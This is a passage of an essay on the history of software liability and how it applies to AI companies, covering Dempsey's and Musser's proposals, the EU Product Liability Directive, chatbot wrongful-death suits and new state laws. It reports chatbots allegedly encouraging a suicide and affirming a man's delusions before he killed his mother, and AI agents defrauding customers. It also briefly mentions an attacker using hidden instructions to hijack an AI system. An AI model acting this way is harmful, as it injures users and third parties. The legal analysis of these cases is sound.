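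The counts are only a rough guide. The researchers warned that their sample might not represent the wider debate and that the coding relied on judgment. Some of their comparisons also seem to include the articles they had dropped. For example, they report that 16 of the 41 articles aimed at better security endorsed product liability, compared with 13 of 130 others, but those groups total 171 articles, not the 123 they kept.

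Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, tried to combine the rival approaches. His *Standards for Software Liability*, published by Lawfare in January 2024, proposed a minimum standard of forbidden practices, drawn from a list of common software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation maintains under a government contract. A company that shipped a product with one of these flaws would be automatically liable if an attacker exploited it and caused damage. A password written permanently into the code is an obvious candidate. For subtler flaws, a safe harbor would protect companies that had followed secure development practices. In all other cases, a court would ask whether the design was defective, as it might with a car. Schneier's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) summed up the scheme as separating easy flaws that the vendor should have fixed from those it could not reasonably have found,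 with a disputed group in between.

Chong and Dempsey would both reward good process, but Chong made process the test of negligence. Under her scheme, a company could have used a good record of independent audits as a defense even for an elementary mistake. Dempsey's floor would remove that defense. He argued that existing guides to secure development describe how to work but do not settle how buggy is too buggy. Microsoft, for example, promotes secure development principles but has still suffered severe incidents because of flawed design, as DFRLab noted.

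Musser reports that many security practitioners object to rules based on a fixed list because even a practice that looks terrible can be reasonable where the risk of attack is low. Dempsey partly avoids this problem by requiring an actual attack and damage. But a company afraid of automatic liability might still spend money removing flaws that nobody was likely to exploit.

### The CrowdStrike problem

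Musser mainly objects that nearly all these proposals cover vulnerabilities and ignore other bugs. He compares two disasters that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In 2017, hackers backed by the Russian state put a destructive program called NotPetya into accounting software made by the Ukrainian company Linkos Group, and it spread worldwide. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike seems to have skipped checks, and it could have limited the damage by sending the update to 1 percent of users first. Musser thinks Linkos almost certainly could not have kept out such capable attackers, yet a rule limited to vulnerabilities could make Linkos liable and not CrowdStrike.

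The example is stronger for CrowdStrike than for Linkos. The Solarium bill would have applied to Linkos only if the company had left a known vulnerability unpatched for 90 days, and a safe harbor like Dempsey's might have protected the company if it had been careful. But neither scheme would have made CrowdStrike pay anything.

Musser gives three further reasons for rejecting the distinction. First, a bug may become a vulnerability only when someone discovers how to exploit it, and a vulnerability can be costly even without an attack. In 2021, after researchers found a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used open-source component, one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. It is unclear whether the proposals would cover the cost of such work.

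His second reason is that tort law seldom holds people liable for crimes that others commit. A landlord may have to protect tenants from foreseeable assaults, but courts have refused to hold a fertilizer manufacturer liable for a terrorist bombing, or a drug company liable when someone poisoned its capsules. Musser finds it strange to start with this difficult kind of duty while not holding developers liable for causing the same losses directly. He compares it to making carmakers pay pedestrians hit by reckless drivers but not drivers hurt when their own cars malfunction.

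Finally, Musser worries that liability could encourage companies to rush out patches. A company approaching the Solarium bill's 90-day deadline would have had to pay if hackers got in, but not if a hasty patch broke its customers' computers. It would therefore have been tempted to release the patch even when the patch was more dangerous than the vulnerability. When Intel's patch for a processor vulnerability slowed some processors by up to 50 percent, customers sued for negligence, but a court dismissed the claim under the economic-loss rule. Musser adds that the main official supporters of liability have been national security bodies, which may care more about shutting out foreign spies than about whether a patch leaves users worse off.

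Musser would limit who can sue and let the claim cover any kind of flaw. He wants the law to treat software development like a profession, so that customers could sue over careless work much as clients sue a lawyer for malpractice. Malpractice is an exception to the economic-loss rule because clients cannot judge a professional's work for themselves, and courts are wary of disclaimers for the same reason. Software users are in a similar position, and usually cannot even see the source code. Developers would owe a professional duty to their customers and to very few others, such as a small, known group for whose benefit they did the work. Lawyers call this relationship near-privity because it is close to privity, the relationship between parties to a contract. Open-source volunteers have no customers, so they would not need a special exemption.

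Musser admits that the comparison with malpractice is imperfect. Developers need no license to practice, professional custom varies widely, and malpractice claims usually target individuals, while most developers work for large companies. For Chong, the more serious problem would be the loss of protection for strangers, such as people attacked through someone else's hijacked computer. Musser accepts that some victims would have no remedy, because he thinks this is true of any limit strict enough to prevent ruinous liability.

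### When one flaw hits every customer

Musser (2025) explains that danger in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*. Every customer receives the same code, so a single flaw can harm all of them at once. The losses then spread to people who depend on those customers, such as passengers whose flights are grounded. Four companies also control more than half of the market for software that protects individual computers, and CrowdStrike alone has about 20 percent. If a lawsuit bankrupted CrowdStrike, many users would lose one of the few major products available to protect them.

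The Solarium bill capped damages at 15 percent of a company's annual revenue but did not make clear whether the cap applied to each lawsuit or to all of them together. SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major hack in 2020, had 425 of the Fortune 500 as clients. Under a cap on each lawsuit, if every one of those clients had sued separately and won the maximum, SolarWinds would have owed 6,375 percent of its annual revenue. A cap on the total would have encouraged victims to rush to court before the money ran out. Limiting claims to customers doesn't solve the problem, since a company can have millions of them. Musser suggests letting the company combine all claims into one mandatory class action, in which a court would divide a fixed share of its annual profits among everyone harmed.

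Chong had worried about ruinous claims from the start, but she did not need to limit her remedy to security flaws. Under her version of negligence, a court would examine how a company built and checked its product, which it could do for CrowdStrike's update as easily as for a buffer overflow. The Navy's drone glitch and Mortenson's mistaken bid involved no hacker, so a law that covered only vulnerabilities would not have applied to either.

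### Europe makes software a product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and names AI systems as an example. American courts still disagree about whether software counts as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself and has to rely on the existing national rules.

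The directive removes several of the barriers that American plaintiffs face. A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive, so a clause like Timberline's would not block such a claim. The directive covers software that costs nothing if a company supplies it commercially, which can include supplying it in exchange for personal data. Chong suggested much the same in 2013. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

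A claimant also does not have to prove that the company promised perfect security or acted carelessly. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company generally has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available.

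A company cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a hacker who exploited its defective product. It can also be liable for failing to provide security updates, though a court may reduce the damages if the user carelessly failed to install one. This treats patching in a more balanced way than the Solarium bill's 90-day rule, because it gives both the company and the user a reason to act.

The directive still keeps the barrier that Chong considered most serious. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Unlike the Solarium bill, which set a $75,000 minimum, the directive requires no minimum loss. However, purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone does not create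 a claim. Victims may still have other claims under national or EU law. The EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's annual sales, whichever is higher, but these fines do not compensate victims.

If the directive had covered the American cases, most of the plaintiffs would still have lost. Mortenson was a company, and its loss was financial. The LinkedIn and Sony hackers stole data without destroying it. A person who lost family photographs to NotPetya might have had a claim, but the businesses it shut down would not have. After CrowdStrike's update, a patient could have sued if the defect had caused an injury by making a hospital's computers fail, but a stranded passenger who had lost only money could not have.

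## Does the software history apply to AI companies?

The software history applies most closely where an AI system causes only financial loss. A customer who loses money because of a faulty AI agent would face much the same obstacles as the plaintiffs Chong described. Families suing over deaths they blame on chatbots are in a stronger position, because the economic-loss rule does not bar claims for physical injury.

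Chong's essays seem to have had little direct influence on the debate about AI. No AI paper that cites "Bad Code" by name has been found, though one may exist. Scholars of AI liability seem to have learned the history of software liability elsewhere. Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) takes its account from Choi's *Crashworthy Code* (2019). Choi and Chong give some of the same reasons for judges' reluctance to impose liability: the economic-loss rule, a wish to protect a valuable industry, and the complexity of software.

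*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) starts from a 1996 paper by one of its co-authors, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum had complained of "ownership without liability", meaning that software companies strengthened their property rights while refusing responsibility for harm. She wrote this 17 years before Chong's series, so the resemblance between Chong and later writers on AI is not evidence that they borrowed from Chong.

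### Was weak liability a mistake?

Writers on AI disagree about whether software's freedom from liability did harm or good. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, treat it as a failing. They examined 283 reported AI failures from 2012 to 2021 and argued that many of the products should never have gone on sale. In Michigan, for example, an algorithm wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the people accused had to file for bankruptcy. Raji and her co-authors were surprised that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. (Judges had let some claims go ahead, including the one over the heart monitor, but that is not the same as a plaintiff winning at trial.)

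They argue that a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. This is persuasive for a fraud detector that accuses innocent people. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose chatbot that helps most of its users and badly harms a few, because a court would have to weigh the benefits against the harms.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, takes the opposite view of the history in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He calls software the main driver of American growth for at least two decades and thinks tort liability could stop that growth. He also points out that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell towers and social media all had some legal protection from lawsuits. But his list leaves out industries that grew without such protection. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how American courts expanded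 liability in response to the car and then to mass-produced goods, and neither industry collapsed.

Ball would keep the protection for traditional software but doubts that it will, or should, last for AI. He considers protecting AI companies that follow agreed best practices, a compromise close to the defense Chong proposed. He also sketches a more unusual scheme in which AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The contract would settle in advance who pays for foreseeable harm, so a florist might get more generous terms than a hospital. In return, AI companies would get protection from tort claims.

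A reader commented under the essay that this misses the main question of what a careless developer owes an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. Ball had suggested that the contracts could provide for strangers, but strangers would have no say in the terms.

Liability could also affect what companies find out about their own products. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that it encourages them to look for risks. Her example is prescription drugs, where the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to keep monitoring side effects after approval. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan fears that AI developers who expect lawsuits may instead avoid investigating or disclosing what their models can do.

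Drug makers have less freedom to ignore their products' risks, because the Food and Drug Administration requires trial evidence before it approves a drug and warnings when new hazards emerge. Sharkey's example therefore supports combining liability with regulation more than it supports relying on liability alone. She and Ramakrishnan both favor that combination.

### Who is bound by the contract?

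AI companies can use the same kind of disclaimer that protected Timberline. Cooper and colleagues note that websites and apps already use such disclaimers. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues that contractual limits on liability put distance between AI companies and the harm they cause, and make injured people less likely to recover damages.

A disclaimer is much less useful against people who never agreed to it, and AI agents can harm many such people. Ball imagines an attacker using hidden instructions to make a company's AI system cause a financial loss to someone with no connection to the company. The developer's terms would not bind that person, but the economic-loss rule would still apply. Someone attacked through a stranger's hijacked computer was in the same position in 2013.

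### Deaths, fraud and distress

The chatbot suits differ from those against LinkedIn and Sony mainly because they involve physical harm. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a Florida boy who had used the company's chatbots. Ramakrishnan sees the ruling as early evidence that plaintiffs can get a negligence claim to a jury when a chatbot has behaved very badly.

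The ruling established only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle the suit and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless or had caused the death. Many other suits have followed. Ramakrishnan lists nine against OpenAI, seven of them filed on 6 November 2025. Another, filed that December, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a psychotic man's belief that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her.

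Financial loss is harder to recover. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer has no claim against the developer under ordinary negligence law, because the loss is purely financial. He compares this to a famous stock trader who lets a talking parrot escape. If people buy shares because of what the parrot says and lose money, the trader owes them nothing. Existing doctrine treats the two cases alike, although most people would think the AI developer more responsible.

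The law has a similar gap for emotional harm. If a chatbot draws a child into sexualized conversations and causes severe distress, the child may have no negligence claim, since courts allow negligence claims for emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes."

Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care by requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. A developer that took reasonable care would still not be liable. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress, because it might make a company liable for retiring a chatbot its users had become attached to. He also rejects a general duty not to enable fraud, because it could expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit if a former student committed crimes online.

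Ramakrishnan's best legal support is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud on an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the court allowed the claim because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan reasons that an AI developer is even more closely connected to the wrong, since it made the agent and did not merely hire it. His argument from AI companies' voluntary safety commitments to governments is weaker because, as he admits, victims would find it hard to show that they had relied on those commitments.

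The proposal would do little about ordinary mistakes. If an AI agent had made the error in Mortenson's bid, it would have committed no fraud or other crime. Ramakrishnan is open to courts exploring whether to go further, for instance when a customer service agent mistakenly makes an offer and a customer loses money by relying on it. But a business that loses money because its AI agent makes a simple error is still in much the same position as Mortenson, and may well have accepted a similar license.

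### Is a chatbot a product?

Sharkey would rely on product liability instead. She argues that courts should decide whether software is a product by looking at the reasons for product liability, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm, rather than asking whether it is tangible. ChatGPT would then count as a product, because every user starts with the same underlying code. An AI agent trained on one law firm's documents to imitate its work might count as a service.

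Existing cases show why Sharkey wants to change the test. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims from people who fell ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia, because it did not consider the ideas in a book a product. But courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. Someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and Sharkey doubts that the person's rights should depend on whether the system's answer was more like a book or a chart.

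Judges in social media cases have also disagreed. A California state court held that product liability did not fit platforms that each user experiences differently. A federal court in the same state allowed claims over particular features, such as endless feeds and the lack of limits on screen time. In *Garcia*, the judge let product liability claims go ahead, but a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind state courts.

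Ramakrishnan doubts that this approach is broad enough. Product liability would not cover harm from a model that a company uses only internally or that thieves steal, and it might not cover many models released for free. It also directs a jury's attention to consumers' interests, even though an AI system can affect many other people.

The choice between strict liability and negligence may matter less than it seems for the families suing over chatbots. Strict liability applies mainly to manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that explodes because of a crack in the glass. When plaintiffs challenge a design, most courts weigh its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care. A business that has lost only money would still face the economic-loss rule.

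### "No model is perfect"

AI companies can also use a version of the argument that nobody can write flawless code. Cooper and co-authors think this argument is more plausible for AI than it was for older software, because even a well-trained model makes some statistical errors. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developer can describe every missed cancer as an expected error.

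General Motors made a similar argument about accident-proof cars, and the answer Chong took from *Larsen* also applies here. An accuracy of 94 percent does not show whether the developer could reasonably have prevented some of the errors or made them less harmful. Choi likewise says that makers of cars, robots and other machines run by software may have a duty to provide for safer crashes, even if they cannot prevent every crash. According to a Lawfare essay on negligence, a court would ask whether an AI system's creators had been careful enough in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining it, much as Chong proposed for software.

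Raji and colleagues accept that no model can handle every unusual case, but argue that a court should easily be able to find a product defective if it cannot perform the basic function it was sold for. They point to the malfunction doctrine, under which a product's failure to perform its obvious function can itself be evidence of a defect.

Ramakrishnan would bring a similar rule into negligence law. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, that behavior alone would be enough to let a jury decide whether the company was careless, and the jury could still side with the company. He thinks plaintiffs need this rule because they may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many outside specialists used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to their models.

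Without some such rule, there could be no one liable for a person's injury. Selbst gives the example of a hospital where an AI system cuts the rate of misdiagnosed cancer screenings from 10 percent to 5 percent. Because machines and doctors make different errors, the system may misdiagnose some patients whom a doctor would have diagnosed correctly. A doctor who had no way of recognizing the error was not negligent. If the developer can also say that some errors are unavoidable, the patient recovers nothing from either of them, even though the hospital has become safer overall.

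### "The user misused it"

Chong objected to policies that made security depend on users' diligence, and AI companies have sometimes blamed users in a similar way. Cooper and her co-authors cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example of treating "the human user as scapegoat."

Raji and colleagues' account of Amazon's facial recognition service shows how weak this defense can be, since a seller that chooses an unsafe default contributes to the misuse. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used the service's default setting to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence level of 95 or 99 percent. But it had promoted the service with levels of 80 or 85 percent and had put the stricter advice in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it had not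 known it needed to change the default.

The defense is stronger when someone deliberately abuses a system. Sharkey argues that a manufacturer may be responsible even then. She relies on a Supreme Court case which held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn of the danger created when another company's asbestos parts were added to its turbines. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn people or build in safeguards once it learns that users are training it on child sexual abuse material. The comparison is imperfect, because adding parts to a turbine is an ordinary use, while training a model on such material is a crime. But the company's knowledge matters in both cases, because a developer that has learned of a particular kind of abuse can no longer call it unforeseeable.

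### New laws

Legislators have begun to deal with some of these problems. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously, though an injured person still needs a valid claim. Another California law from that year lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Bills in other states had a similar focus. A 2025 Michigan bill would let minors harmed by companion chatbots seek punitive damages, and a 2026 Florida bill would let minors and their guardians sue for up to $10,000 per violation.

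The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, is broader. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers for product liability.

Other laws regulate developers without compensating anyone. California and New York require the developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety procedures and report incidents. The FTC can act against companies that make misleading claims about AI products or sell products that cause substantial harm consumers cannot reasonably avoid. State attorneys general often enforce similar laws. According to Raji and colleagues, the FTC cannot formally impose a fine under its main consumer protection power, but it often reaches settlements that allow fines for later violations.

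If an AI sales agent defrauded customers, the FTC might be able to make the developer withdraw it, but the customers could still have no claim against the developer for the money they lost.
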